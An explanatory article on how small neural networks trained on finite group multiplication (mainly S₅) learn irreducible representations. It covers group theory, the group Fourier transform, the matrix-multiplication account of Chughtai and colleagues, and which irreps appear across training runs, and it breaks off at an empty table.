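# Which group representations neural networks learn when trained on finite group composition

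## What does a network have to learn to multiply in a finite group?

A finite group is a finite collection of elements with a rule that combines any two of them into a third. For example, the 120 rearrangements of five objects form a group whose rule is to carry out one rearrangement after another. Small neural networks trained on part of a group's multiplication table can learn to fill in the rest with almost no errors. Since 2023, this task, called group composition, has been a test case in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out a network's algorithm from its weights.

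The weights of the trained networks concentrate on a few of the group's irreducible representations, which are ways of writing its elements as matrices. These few representations differ from one training run to the next. Researchers disagree about the computation behind this pattern. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) argued in *A Toy Model of Universality* that the networks multiply the matrices. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained the same kind of network in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and concluded that its neurons detect cosets, the equal-sized blocks into which a subgroup divides the group. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) then proposed a description meant to cover both sets of findings in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*.

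### Groups, subgroups and cosets

The rule of a group must be associative, so that (ab)c = a(bc). There must be an identity element e, with ea = ae = a for every element a, and every a must have an inverse a⁻¹, with aa⁻¹ = a⁻¹a = e. The order of the group, |G|, is its number of elements. The products ab and ba need not be equal, and in most of the groups discussed here they often differ.

S₃, the group of permutations of three objects, has six elements. Write 312 for the permutation that sends 1 to 3, 2 to 1 and 3 to 2. Products run from right to left: ab means "first b, then a", so ab sends an object i to a(b(i)). Take a = 213, which swaps 1 and 2, and b = 321, which swaps 1 and 3. Then ab = 312, while ba = 231. (Stander and colleagues also read products from right to left, but they treat a permutation as a shuffle of positions in a list, so left and right trade places in their worked examples.)

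A subgroup is a subset of a group that is itself a group, so it contains all products and inverses of its elements. In S₃, the two permutations that leave object 3 in place form a subgroup, H = {123, 213}, called the stabiliser of 3.

Multiplying every element of H by a fixed element g gives the left coset gH or the right coset Hg. Because H is the stabiliser of 3, every element of gH first leaves 3 alone and then applies g, so a left coset contains the permutations that send 3 to the same place. For g = 321, the left coset is {321, 231}, and both members send 3 to 1. Every element of Hg applies g first and then permutes only the objects other than 3, so a right coset contains the permutations that send the same object to 3. For the same g, the right coset is {321, 312}, and both members send 1 to 3. The left cosets of any subgroup divide the group into non-overlapping blocks of equal size,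 and so do the right cosets, but the two divisions usually differ.

The same description applies to S₅, the group of 120 permutations of five objects. The stabiliser of object 5, H₅, has 24 elements and is isomorphic to S₄. It has five left cosets, one for each position object 5 can be moved to, and five right cosets, one for each object that can be moved to position 5.

Stabilisers of different objects are conjugate subgroups. The conjugate of H by g, written gHg⁻¹, is the set of all elements ghg⁻¹ with h in H. Each of these elements undoes g, applies an element of H, and then redoes g. If H is the stabiliser of 5, then gHg⁻¹ is the stabiliser of g(5), so H₁ to H₅ are all conjugates of one another. They have the same structure but contain different sets of permutations. They also share cosets. For example, the permutations that send 5 to 1 form both a left coset of H₅ and a right coset of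 H₁. The coset account of these networks depends on this overlap.

A subgroup that equals all its conjugates is normal, and its left and right cosets coincide. Every permutation can be written as a product of swaps of two objects in different ways, but the number of swaps for a given permutation is always even or always odd. The 60 even permutations of five objects form a normal subgroup of S₅, the alternating group A₅. The only other normal subgroups of S₅ are the whole group and the identity alone.

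If a subgroup is normal, the cosets of a and b determine the coset of ab. A₅ is normal, and its cosets are the even and odd permutations, so the parities of a and b determine the parity of ab. H₅ is not normal. Knowing where a and b send 5 is not always enough to find where ab sends 5, because ab sends 5 to a(b(5)), and b(5) may not be 5. Parity can be computed without this extra information, but a network that used only parity would still have 60 candidates for ab.

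### Elements as matrices

A representation of dimension d assigns to each group element g an invertible d × d matrix ρ(g), so that ρ(ab) = ρ(a)ρ(b). Multiplying the matrices corresponds to multiplying the elements. The identity element goes to the identity matrix I. The matrices in this literature mostly have real entries.

Cyclic groups give the easiest case. The cyclic group Cₙ consists of the powers r⁰, r¹, …, rⁿ⁻¹ of a single element r, with rⁿ = e, and it describes the rotations of a regular polygon with n corners. Multiplying two elements adds their exponents modulo n, so composition in a cyclic group is modular addition. For each whole number m between 0 and n/2 (both ends excluded) there is a representation by rotations of the plane:

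```
ρₘ(rᵏ) =  | cos θ   −sin θ |        θ = 2πmk / n
          | sin θ    cos θ |
```

Multiplying two of these matrices adds their angles, so ρ satisfies the condition. The number m acts as a frequency. In C₅, each application of r rotates the plane by 72 degrees when m = 1 and by 144 degrees when m = 2.

A representation is irreducible, or an irrep, if no smaller subspace (other than the zero vector) is mapped to itself by all its matrices. The rotations above are irreducible because no line through the origin is mapped to itself by all of them. Every representation of a finite group splits into irreps. In suitable coordinates, all its matrices have the same pattern of blocks along the diagonal, with one irrep in each block, so it is enough to list the irreps.

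Permutation matrices give an example of a representation that splits into irreps. Each permutation of five objects can act on five-dimensional space by moving the i-th coordinate axis to the position where it sends object i. Every one of these matrices leaves the vector (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) unchanged, so the line through that vector splits off and carries the trivial irrep, which sends every element to the number 1. The remaining four-dimensional space consists of the vectors whose entries sum to zero, and the irrep on it is called the standard irrep. Wu and colleagues describe the projections of the five axis vectors onto this space as five evenly spaced vectors on a sphere in four dimensions. The standard irrep permutes these vectors just as S₅ permutes the objects. For S₃, the three projected vectors are the corners of an equilateral triangle in the plane, and the six matrices are the triangle's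 symmetries: the identity, two rotations and three reflections. The stabiliser of one corner consists of the identity and the reflection through that corner.

S₅ has seven irreps.

| Irrep of S₅ | Dimension d | Matrix entries d² | Faithful? | Description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 1 | 1 | no | sends every permutation to 1 |
| Sign | 1 | 1 | no | +1 for even permutations, −1 for odd ones |
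| Standard | 4 | 16 | yes | permutation matrices without the trivial part |
| Standard-sign | 4 | 16 | yes | the standard matrices times the sign |
| 5d_a | 5 | 25 | yes | one of a pair |
| 5d_b | 5 | 25 | yes | the matrices of 5d_a times the sign |
| 6d | 6 | 36 | yes | the largest irrep |

A faithful representation gives different elements different matrices. The sign irrep of S₅ is not faithful, because it has only two values for 120 permutations. Every irrep of S₅ with more than one dimension is faithful. The elements that a representation sends to the identity matrix I always form a normal subgroup, and the only normal subgroups of S₅ are the identity alone, A₅ and the whole group. An irrep that sent all of A₅ to I could distinguish at most even permutations from odd ones, so it would have only one dimension.

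The squares of the seven dimensions add up to 1 + 1 + 16 + 16 + 25 + 25 + 36 = 120, the order of the group. This equality holds for the complex irreps of any finite group, and it also holds for the real irreps of S₅ because all of the group's complex irreps can be written with real entries. It fails for the real irreps of cyclic groups such as C₅, whose squared dimensions add up to 1 + 4 + 4 = 9 instead of 5. The four entries of a rotation matrix contain only two independent functions, a cosine and a sine, so counting independent functions instead of entries gives the correct total of 1 + 2 + 2 = 5.

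The character of a representation is the trace of its matrix, the sum of the diagonal entries: χ(g) = tr ρ(g). For the rotations above it is 2 cos θ. For the standard irrep of S₅ it is the number of objects that the permutation leaves in place, minus one, so it is 4 at the identity, 2 at a single swap and −1 at a permutation that moves everything. In both examples the character is largest at the identity, and this holds in general. Some power of every element of a finite group is the identity, so the same power of ρ(g) is I, and every eigenvalue of ρ(g) is a complex number of absolute value 1. The trace is the sum of the d eigenvalues, so it can equal d only if they are all 1, and then ρ(g) = I. When ρ is faithful, this happens only at the identity.

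### The Fourier transform on a group

Each position in the matrices of an irrep, such as the second row and third column, gives a function on the group that sends g to the entry at that position in g's matrix. This function can be written as a list of |G| numbers. The seven irreps of S₅ give 120 such functions in total, and in coordinates where the matrices preserve lengths, these functions are all perpendicular to one another. Since S₅ has 120 elements, the functions on it form a 120-dimensional space, and the 120 matrix-entry functions are a basis for it. Every function on S₅ is therefore a sum of contributions from the seven irreps in exactly one way.

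The group Fourier transform computes those contributions. It turns a function f into one matrix for each irrep, and a second formula recovers f from the matrices:

```
f̂(ρ) = Σ_g  f(g) ρ(g)

f(g) = (1/|G|) Σ_ρ  d_ρ · tr[ f̂(ρ) ρ(g⁻¹) ]
```

Here d_ρ is the dimension of ρ. On a cyclic group, the entries are cosine and sine waves, and the formulas reduce to the ordinary discrete Fourier transform, with one frequency for each two-dimensional irrep. On other groups, irreps replace frequencies.

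For example, let f be the function on S₃ that is 1 at the identity and 0 elsewhere. Its transform is the identity matrix for every irrep, so by the second formula f is one sixth of the sum of the characters, each weighted by its dimension: (trivial + sign + 2 × the character of the two-dimensional irrep)/6. This equals (1 + 1 + 4)/6 = 1 at the identity, (1 − 1 + 0)/6 = 0 at a swap, and (1 + 1 − 2)/6 = 0 at a rotation of the triangle.

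A candidate answer c is right when c = ab, or equivalently when abc⁻¹ = e, so its ideal score is f(abc⁻¹). Writing this function out exactly takes every irrep of the group. But a network answers with the highest-scoring candidate, so it can leave out some irreps and give the others any weights that keep the right candidate's score above the rest. The sign irrep alone would not be enough for S₅, because 60 candidates would tie for the highest score. Many other selections would work, so it isn't obvious in advance which irreps a network will learn.

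Researchers can also use the transform to compute what share of any list of weights with one entry per group element belongs to each irrep. Chughtai and colleagues note that random initial weights are spread across the irreps in proportion to d²/|G|, which for S₅ means about 13% for the standard irrep and 30% for the six-dimensional one. Training moves the weights far from those proportions.

### The network and its training

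The usual network has one hidden layer and receives each of the two elements, a and b, as a one-hot vector, a list of |G| entries that are all zero except for a 1 that marks the element. These vectors only label the elements. They don't encode whether two permutations share a coset or whether one is the inverse of the other. One matrix, the left embedding, turns a into a list of numbers (256 in the S₅ experiments), and a separate right embedding does the same for b. Separate embeddings make sense because ab and ba can differ. The hidden layer forms weighted sums of both lists and applies a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A final matrix, the unembedding, converts the result into one logit, or raw score, for each candidate answer c.

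No nonlinear step stands between an embedding and the hidden layer, so the two collapse into a single table of numbers. Wu and colleagues use this to write the whole network as a sum over its neurons:

```
score(c | a, b) = β(c) + Σᵢ uᵢ(c) · ReLU[ lᵢ(a) + rᵢ(b) ]
```

Neuron i consists of three functions on the group: lᵢ for the left input, rᵢ for the right input and uᵢ for the output. Some versions of the network leave out the bias term β(c). For S₅, which has 120 elements, describing 128 neurons takes 128 × 3 × 120 = 46,080 numbers, not counting the bias. We can take the Fourier transform of each of the 384 functions or look for subgroups on whose cosets it is constant, so both rival accounts start from the same functions.

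The formula also shows why the task is hard. The inputs a and b meet only inside the ReLU, where the network adds a number that depends on a to a number that depends on b. Without the ReLU, the scores could not be right even for a group of two elements, e and a swap s. The score of e minus the score of s would be a sum p(a) + q(b). This difference would have to be positive for (e, e) and (s, s), whose product is e, and negative for (e, s) and (s, e), whose product is s. But the two positive differences and the two negative ones have the same total, p(e) + p(s) + q(e) + q(s), which is a contradiction. The same contradiction arises in S₅, which contains such a pair. A network that composes permutations must therefore produce something that behaves like multiplication from addition and a cut-off at zero, and the competing accounts mostly try to explain how it does this.

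For S₅ there are 120 × 120 = 14,400 possible inputs. Chughtai and colleagues trained on 40% of them (5,760 pairs) and tested on pairs outside the training set, as did Stander and colleagues. Both used 128 hidden neurons, 250,000 passes over the training set, a learning rate of 0.001, and the Adam optimiser or its close variant AdamW. Weight decay, which steadily pushes the network towards smaller weights, was set to 1.0. Chughtai and colleagues repeated the S₅ experiment with 50 seeds, the numbers that fix a run's random choices such as its initial weights, and Stander and colleagues ran it 128 times. The network is larger than needed for the task. When Chughtai and colleagues varied the hidden layer between 32 and 256 neurons, the smaller networks often failed to generalise, but they saw no noticeable effect of size on which irreps appeared.

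Wu and colleagues trained their 100 networks differently, using plain Adam with a learning rate of 0.01, weight decay of 0.0002 and 25,000 passes. (The two weight-decay figures are not directly comparable, because Adam and AdamW apply weight decay differently.) Their networks generalised in about a tenth of the time, and they noticed no significant difference in the end result. This makes it less likely that the training recipe explains the later disagreements, though the comparison is informal.

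These networks show grokking, which Power and colleagues first reported in 2022. A network that groks fits its training examples early, does badly on all others for a long time, and then rather suddenly gets those right too. In the main S₅ run of Chughtai and colleagues, the network had memorised its training pairs after about 2,000 passes through the training data, but its test error dropped sharply only between about 87,000 and 120,000 passes.

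### Why researchers chose this task

For group composition, unlike for a language model, researchers can write down the correct output for every input, run every input, and list in advance the concepts that the model might use. The multiplication table gives the right answer for each pair. Wu and colleagues needed 2.2 seconds on average to run one of their S₅ networks on all 14,400 inputs, so its exact accuracy can be found by counting the correct outputs. Mathematicians worked out the candidate features long ago. In S₅, a researcher who suspects that a neuron depends on an irrep has seven to check, and Stander and colleagues could test each neuron against all 156 subgroups.

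Chughtai and colleagues also wanted to test the universality hypothesis, which holds that networks trained on similar tasks learn similar features and circuits. Finite groups suit this test because they provide infinitely many related tasks with a common theory. Permutation groups are especially important because every finite group is a subgroup of one.

The choice of S₅ is partly a compromise over size. Wu and colleagues found that much smaller groups leave too few training pairs for grokking to appear. Stander and colleagues took about 100 hours to train one network on S₆, which has 720 elements and 518,400 pairs, compared with 8 hours on S₅.

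## How could a network compute the product with representation matrices?

A representation turns multiplication in the group into multiplication of matrices. A network could therefore solve the task by converting a and b into matrices, multiplying these, and finding the group element to which the result belongs. Chughtai and colleagues argued that trained networks do this, and they called the algorithm group composition via representations, or GCR. For an irrep ρ of dimension d, it has three steps:

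1. The embeddings turn a and b into the d × d matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. The hidden layer multiplies them, which gives ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab).
3. The unembedding gives every candidate c the score tr[ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹)], which equals χ(abc⁻¹), the character of abc⁻¹.

The first step is easy for a network, because an embedding is a table that can hold any numbers for each group element, including the entries of its matrix. The third step is easy too. The matrix ρ(c⁻¹) doesn't depend on the input, so its entries can serve as fixed weights, and the score is a weighted sum of the entries of ρ(ab):

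```
tr[ ρ(ab) ρ(c⁻¹) ]  =  Σᵢⱼ  ρ(ab)ᵢⱼ · ρ(c⁻¹)ⱼᵢ
```

Only the second step multiplies a number that depends on a by one that depends on b, so only that step needs the ReLUs.

GCR generalises an algorithm for modular addition. Nanda and colleagues had reported, also in 2023, that a network trained to add modulo 113 computed cosines and sines of its inputs and combined them using trigonometric identities. In a cyclic group, these cosines and sines are the entries of the rotation matrices, and the identity cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β gives one entry of the product of two rotation matrices. The character gives candidate c the score 2 cos(α + β − γ), where α, β and γ are the rotation angles of a, b and c. This score is largest when α + β = γ.

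### Why the correct answer gets the highest score

The character χ(g) is at most d, and it reaches d only if ρ(g) is the identity matrix I. (A shear, which slides the plane sideways, also has only 1s as eigenvalues, but repeating it never brings the plane back to where it started, whereas some power of ρ(g) is I.)

Now let g = abc⁻¹. For the correct candidate, c = ab, g is the identity element and the score is d, the highest possible. Another candidate ties with it exactly when ρ(abc⁻¹) = I, or equivalently ρ(c) = ρ(ab). The number of candidates with the highest score therefore equals the number of group elements that ρ sends to I, which is one if ρ is faithful and more than one otherwise.

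A network can also add up the scores from several irreps, each with a positive weight. The correct candidate has the highest score in each irrep, so it also has the highest total. Another candidate can tie with it only if every irrep sends that candidate to the same matrix as ab, so several irreps can single out ab even if none of them is faithful. In C₆, the irrep that rotates the plane by 120 degrees for each application of r sends both e and r³ to the identity. The sign irrep, which sends r to −1, sends e, r² and r⁴ to the identity. Since e is the only element that both irreps send to the identity, the sum of their scores has a unique maximum.

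For the standard irrep of S₅, the score of c is the number of objects that c and ab send to the same position, minus one. This is because the character of a permutation in this irrep is the number of objects it leaves in place, minus one, and abc⁻¹ leaves an object in place exactly when ab and c send the same object to that position. The table sorts the 120 candidates by abc⁻¹, the permutation that takes c to the correct answer ab.

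| abc⁻¹ | Candidates | Standard score | Sign score | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| identity (c is correct) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| one swap | 10 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| cycle of three objects | 20 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| two separate swaps | 15 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| cycle of four objects | 30 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| cycle of five objects | 24 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| cycle of three and a swap | 20 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

With the standard irrep alone, the correct answer scores 2 higher than the next-best candidates, the ten that differ from it by a swap. All ten have the wrong parity, so adding the sign score lowers their scores and increases the correct answer's lead to 3. This explains why a network might learn the sign irrep even though the standard irrep can solve the task alone and the sign irrep can't.

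### Multiplying signs with ReLUs

In one dimension the "matrices" are single numbers, and the second step of GCR becomes the multiplication of two signs. Write s(a) for the sign of a, which is +1 for an even permutation and −1 for an odd one. A neuron can only add or subtract s(a) and s(b) before it applies its cut-off, but for signs this is enough:

```
s(a)   s(b)   |s(a) − s(b)|   1 − |s(a) − s(b)|   s(a)·s(b)
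 +1     +1          0                +1              +1
 +1     −1          2                −1              −1
 −1     +1          2                −1              −1
 −1     −1          0                +1              +1
```

The last two columns agree in all four cases. Two ReLUs produce the absolute value, because |u| = ReLU(u) + ReLU(−u). Wu and colleagues write the whole circuit as follows:

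```
score(c)  =  s(c)  −  s(c)·ReLU[ s(a) − s(b) ]  −  s(c)·ReLU[ s(b) − s(a) ]
          =  s(c)·s(a)·s(b)
          =  s(abc⁻¹)
```

The last line uses the fact that a permutation and its inverse have the same sign. The circuit has two neurons, both with output weights −s(c). The first term, s(c), does not depend on the input, so it comes from the output bias.

One neuron would not be enough to tell whether the product is even or odd. Stander and colleagues describe a neuron that receives s(a) − s(b) and is active only when a is even and b is odd, in which case the product must be odd. It outputs zero in the other three cases, two of which give an even product and one an odd product. A second neuron with the signs reversed identifies the remaining odd case. Every network they trained had at least two sign neurons.

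The networks of Chughtai and colleagues had no output bias. In an appendix, they trace how their main S₅ network multiplies signs without one, using neurons of four kinds:

```
s(a)·s(b)  =  ½ |s(a) + s(b)|  −  ½ |s(a) − s(b)|

           =  ½ ReLU[ s(a) + s(b)]  +  ½ ReLU[−s(a) − s(b)]
            − ½ ReLU[ s(a) − s(b)]  −  ½ ReLU[−s(a) + s(b)]
```

The two minus signs are essential because without them the sum of the four neurons is the same for every input, since one of the two absolute values is always 2 and the other is 0. The appendix omits them when it prints the product, but the unembedding supplies them. The appendix reports that neurons receiving s(a) + s(b) or its negative feed into the logits with weights proportional to s(c⁻¹), and neurons receiving a difference feed in with weights proportional to −s(c⁻¹). The main network has seven sign neurons, four that receive a sum or its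 negative and three that receive a difference, and one neuron apparently takes part in two copies of the circuit. In other runs, Chughtai and colleagues often found exactly four sign neurons.

Wu and colleagues give a formula that covers both versions. Let p be the strength of the neurons that receive s(a) + s(b) or its negative, and q the strength of those that receive a difference. If the output bias is (q − p)·s(c), the total score is (p + q)·s(abc⁻¹). When p = 0, this is the two-neuron circuit. When p = q, the bias is zero and all four kinds of neuron are necessary.

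Researchers on all sides accept the sign circuit. Stander and colleagues reject GCR as a description of these networks, and say they found no stored representation matrices or matrix multiplication for any irrep other than the sign irrep.

### What the main S₅ network contained

For larger irreps, the support for GCR comes from measurements. Chughtai and colleagues studied one S₅ network in detail and looked for evidence of each step in its logits, weights and neurons. Then they deleted parts of the network to see which ones mattered.

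Under GCR, the logits should be a weighted sum of characters. The S₅ network has 120 logits for each of 14,400 inputs. For each irrep, Chughtai and colleagues computed the correlation between all 1,728,000 logits and the corresponding values of χ(abc⁻¹). The correlation was 0.509 for the sign irrep, 0.767 for the standard irrep, and zero for the others. These two are the network's key representations, the irreps that it uses. Characters of different irreps are perpendicular to one another, so the squared correlations can be added, and the two characters together account for 84.8% of the variance of the logits. Judging by the ratio of the correlations, the sign character has about two thirds of the weight of the standard character, and half the weight would be enough to produce the lead of 3 in the table above.

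When Chughtai and colleagues replaced the logits with their best approximation by the two characters, the test loss fell by 70%. (The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the network assigns to the right answer.) So the 15% of logit variance that the characters do not explain did not help the network on this task. They attribute this 15% to the hidden layer, which they think can only approximate the matrix product and so leaves other terms in the logits. In the four S₅ runs that they tabulate, characters explained between 39% and 85% of the logit variance, so the main network was a favourable case.

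They next measured how much of each weight matrix belongs to each irrep.

| Weights | Sign | Standard | Rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left embedding | 6.95% | 93.0% | 0.00% |
| Right embedding | 6.95% | 93.0% | 0.00% |
| Unembedding | 9.58% | 84.5% | 5.96% |

The sign irrep has one matrix entry and the standard irrep has 16, so the embeddings vary along only 17 of a possible 120 independent directions, as the first step of GCR requires. The unembedding fits a little less closely, but the part that doesn't fit seems to be noise, because removing it lowered the loss by 12%.

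Of the hidden neurons, 7 were sign neurons, 119 were standard neurons, and 2 were always off. No neuron mixed the two irreps. Chughtai and colleagues then asked how much of the neurons' output varies with the entries of ρ(a), how much with those of ρ(b), and how much with those of the product ρ(ab).

| Neurons | ρ(a) | ρ(b) | ρ(ab) | Rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 sign neurons | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.00% |
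| 119 standard neurons | 39.6% | 37.1% | 11.3% | 12.1% |

The sign circuit explains the first row. For all four combinations of signs, ReLU[s(a) + s(b)] equals ½(1 + s(a) + s(b) + s(a)s(b)). Apart from the constant, this has three terms of equal size, one for each input and one for their product.

In the second row, only 11.3% of the variance lies in the product directions, which seems low for neurons that are supposed to compute the product. Part of the reason is that ReLU(u) = u/2 + |u|/2. The first term is a sum of a number for a and a number for b, so only the second can contain a product. Any ReLU network will therefore have a lot of ρ(a) and ρ(b) in its neurons. But the standard neurons also have a 12.1% remainder that the sign neurons lack. Chughtai and colleagues suggest that this remainder is a by-product of multiplying matrices with a single layer of ReLUs, and they report that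 removing it does not affect performance.

They could also extract the matrices. After projecting the neurons' outputs onto the ρ(ab) directions, they found a change of coordinates that turned the projected outputs into the matrices ρ(ab), exactly for the sign irrep and with a mean squared error below 10⁻⁸ for the standard irrep. The method failed for irreps that the network had not learned. The projection limits what this result shows, because it already discards everything except functions of ρ(ab). The match shows that the neurons together cover all 16 directions of the standard irrep, so that a linear map can read off any entry of the matrix, but it does not show how the neurons produce those entries.

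The third step of GCR is the easiest to compare with the weights. In the coordinates of the recovered matrices, the map from the standard neurons to the logits should give the same weight to every pair of matching entries in ρ(ab) and ρ(c⁻¹), and zero weight to all other pairs. Chughtai and colleagues found this pattern. The standard irrep accounted for 93.4% of the variance of the map from the standard neurons, and the sign irrep accounted for 99.9% of the variance of the map from the sign neurons.

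The deletions, or ablations, had the largest effects. For comparison, a network that assigns the same probability to all 120 candidates has a loss of log 120, or about 4.79.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000238 |
| Remove the standard ρ(ab) directions from the neurons | 7.55 |
| Remove the sign ρ(ab) direction from the neurons | 0.0009 |
| Remove the standard character from the logits | 7.23 |
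| Remove the sign character from the logits | 0.0006 |
| Remove both characters from the logits | 7.60 |
| Keep only the part of the unembedding outside both irreps | 4.80 |
| Replace the neurons with the exact entries of ρ(ab) | 0.00000070 |

Removing the standard ρ(ab) directions makes the network do worse than uniform guessing, even though they account for only about a ninth of the standard neurons' variance. Removing the ρ(a) and ρ(b) directions, which account for more than three quarters of that variance, leaves the loss unchanged. Removing the sign irrep has a much smaller effect than removing the standard ρ(ab) directions. The loss rises by a factor of a few hundred but stays low, as one would expect from an irrep that only widens the margin of an answer that already scores highest.

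These results show that the network's performance depends on the part of its hidden layer that varies with ρ(ab). They are weaker evidence about which algorithm the network uses, because a different computation could also produce outputs that vary with ρ(ab), as Stander and colleagues later objected.

### When the algorithm appears during training

Chughtai and colleagues used the same decomposition to follow the network through training. The sign character appeared in the logits after about 250 passes through the training data and the standard character after about 50,000. The test error dropped sharply only after about 87,000 passes, so the components of the general solution were present well before the network generalised.

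To separate this solution from memorisation, they tracked two quantities. Restricted loss is the loss when the hidden layer keeps only the ρ(ab) directions of the key representations, which span 17 of its 128 dimensions. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when those directions are removed, so it measures how well the network does from memory. Excluded loss first fell as the network memorised its training pairs. Between about 2,200 and 87,000 passes, it rose again and restricted loss began to fall. During this period the network still got its training pairs right but relied less and less on memory.

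The sum of the squared weights peaked at the end of memorisation and then declined. Chughtai and colleagues conclude that weight decay drives the change, because the general solution performs equally well with smaller weights. They argue that grokking happens when the network finally loses the memorised solution, whose interference had until then caused wrong answers on new pairs.

### Multiplying larger matrices

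The sign circuit works because a sign has only two values, but the standard irrep of S₅ requires multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices. Each of the 16 entries in the result is a sum of four products, ρ(a)ᵢ₁ρ(b)₁ⱼ + … + ρ(a)ᵢ₄ρ(b)₄ⱼ, which makes 64 products in total. The measurements in the S₅ network do not show how one layer of ReLUs could compute them.

The problem would be easy if the neurons squared their inputs instead of applying a ReLU. For any two numbers x and y, xy = ¼[(x + y)² − (x − y)²], so two squaring neurons can compute one product exactly. Putting this into the formula for the character gives a complete network:

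```
χ(abc⁻¹)  =  ¼ Σᵢⱼₖ  ρ(c⁻¹)ₖᵢ · { [ρ(a)ᵢⱼ + ρ(b)ⱼₖ]²  −  [ρ(a)ᵢⱼ − ρ(b)ⱼₖ]² }
```

Each square is one neuron. It adds a number for a to a number for b, as the architecture requires, and its output weights are the entries of ρ(c⁻¹). The standard irrep takes 64 pairs of neurons, or 128 neurons, which happens to be the size of the hidden layer in the S₅ experiments. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) also constructs a two-layer network with squaring neurons that composes two group elements perfectly. Theorists often prefer squaring activations. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses them because they make training easier to analyse. It cites earlier work in which networks learned similar features with squaring and with ReLUs, and in which the quadratic part of the activation was essential.

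That makes GCR a plausible algorithm for these architectures, but the networks in dispute have ReLUs. Chughtai and colleagues acknowledge that the matrix multiplication is hard to interpret and say that they expect it to work much like the sign circuit. As an illustration they give a formula for multiplying two numbers that can each be −1, 0 or 1. It amounts to the following:

```
φ(t)  =  ReLU(t − 1) + ReLU(−t − 1)

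x·y   =  φ(x + y) − φ(x − y)
```

The formula is correct. For x = y = 1, for example, φ(2) = 1 and φ(0) = 0, so the result is 1. It takes four ReLUs, because φ contains two and appears twice. In suitable coordinates, the matrices of the standard irrep do have only −1, 0 and 1 as entries. But there is reason to doubt that the S₅ network works this way. Each ReLU in the formula needs the constant −1, and the hidden layer had no bias. An embedding could supply the constant instead, but the measured embeddings consisted almost entirely of the sign and standard irreps, and a constant belongs to neither.

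The number of neurons is also a problem. With four ReLUs for each of the 64 products, the standard irrep would need 256 neurons, but the network had only 119 for it. Chughtai and colleagues suggest that networks might use a method with fewer multiplications, such as Strassen's algorithm, which would reduce the 64 products to 49. That would still require 196 neurons, and some of the numbers the algorithm multiplies are sums of matrix entries, which can fall outside the range where the formula holds. Chughtai and colleagues offer no evidence that any network uses this algorithm.

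A network does not have to compute the products one at a time. A standard neuron can add up any combination of the 16 entries of ρ(a) and any combination of the 16 entries of ρ(b) before the cut-off. Its output can then contain any of the 256 products of an entry of ρ(a) with an entry of ρ(b), but the entries of ρ(ab) span only 16 of those 256 dimensions. If the combinations were random, very little of the neurons' output would lie in those 16 dimensions. In the S₅ network, though, they contained nearly half of the variance outside the ρ(a) and ρ(b) directions (11.3% out of 23.4%), which suggests that the combinations follow some pattern. GCR does not specify one, which is why Wu and colleagues say that it leaves the ReLU computations "as a black box".

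## Which representations do trained networks learn, and how much do they vary between runs?

GCR works with any set of irreps that together distinguish all the group's elements, so we can't predict from the algorithm alone which ones a network will use. The main S₅ network used the sign and standard irreps. To find out how typical that was, Chughtai and colleagues trained networks on seven groups with two architectures, using four seeds for each combination, for a total of 56 runs. They also trained another 50 networks on S₅, all with the usual architecture, a multilayer perceptron (MLP) with one hidden layer.

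The seven groups are the cyclic groups C₁₁₃ and C₁₁₈, the dihedral groups D₅₉ and D₆₁, and S₅, S₆ and A₅. The dihedral group Dₙ consists of the n rotations and n reflections of a regular polygon with n sides. Its two-dimensional irreps have frequencies, like those of a cyclic group. For odd n, it also has a sign irrep that sends rotations to +1 and reflections to −1.

The second architecture is a one-layer transformer, a small version of the design behind language models. It reads a, b and an equals sign as a sequence and has 512 hidden neurons instead of 128.

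### When a network counts as using an irrep

Chughtai and colleagues count an irrep as key if the correlation between its character and the logits is above 0.005. This threshold is very low, corresponding to 0.0025% of the variance of the logits. The threshold made no difference in the main S₅ network, where only the sign and standard irreps had any correlation, but it matters more on the cyclic groups.

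One MLP trained on C₁₁₈ learned these key frequencies, in this order: 31, 49, 1, 12, 22, 45, 2, 20, 24, 28, 44, 56. The last six are doubles of the first six. (Frequencies m and 118 − m describe the same irrep, so twice 31, or 62, appears as 56.) Applying a ReLU to a wave also produces waves at multiples of the wave's frequency, so the last six may be faint by-products of the first six. The four MLPs trained on C₁₁₈ have 12, 12, 11 and 12 key irreps, or 6, 7, 8 and 7 without the frequencies that are double an earlier one.

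The table gives the range of the original counts over four seeds.

| Group | Elements | Dimensions of non-trivial irreps | Key irreps, MLP | Key irreps, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C₁₁₃ | 113 | 2 (56 irreps) | 10–15 | 3–4 |
| C₁₁₈ | 118 | 1; 2 (58 irreps) | 11–12 | 3–5 |
| D₅₉ | 118 | 1; 2 (29 irreps) | 9–12 | 3–5 |
| D₆₁ | 122 | 1; 2 (30 irreps) | 11–15 | 3–9 |
| S₅ | 120 | 1, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6 | 2–4 | 2 |
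| S₆ | 720 | 1, 5, 5, 5, 5, 9, 9, 10, 10, 16 | 3–5 | 1–2 |
| A₅ | 60 | 3, 3, 4, 5 | 3–4 | 1–3 |

On average, the transformers learned fewer irreps than the MLPs in every group, although they have more parameters. The low threshold exaggerates the difference on the cyclic groups, because none of the transformers' lists there contains a doubled frequency, but it doesn't fully explain it. In D₆₁ and A₅, the transformer with the most key irreps had not solved the task cleanly. The D₆₁ transformer with nine key irreps had a test loss of 0.065, while the other three had losses below 0.00001. The A₅ transformer with three key irreps also had an unusually high test loss, 0.195.

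### The irreps that appeared on S₅, S₆ and A₅

In the 50 S₅ runs, the sign and standard irreps appeared most often. Standard-sign, 5d_a and 5d_b appeared less often, at roughly equal rates, and the six-dimensional irrep never appeared. Most networks had two key irreps, typically sign and standard, and some had more.

The runs with four seeds per group show the same variety. Each entry lists the irreps in the order the network learned them.

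| Group | Seed | MLP | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
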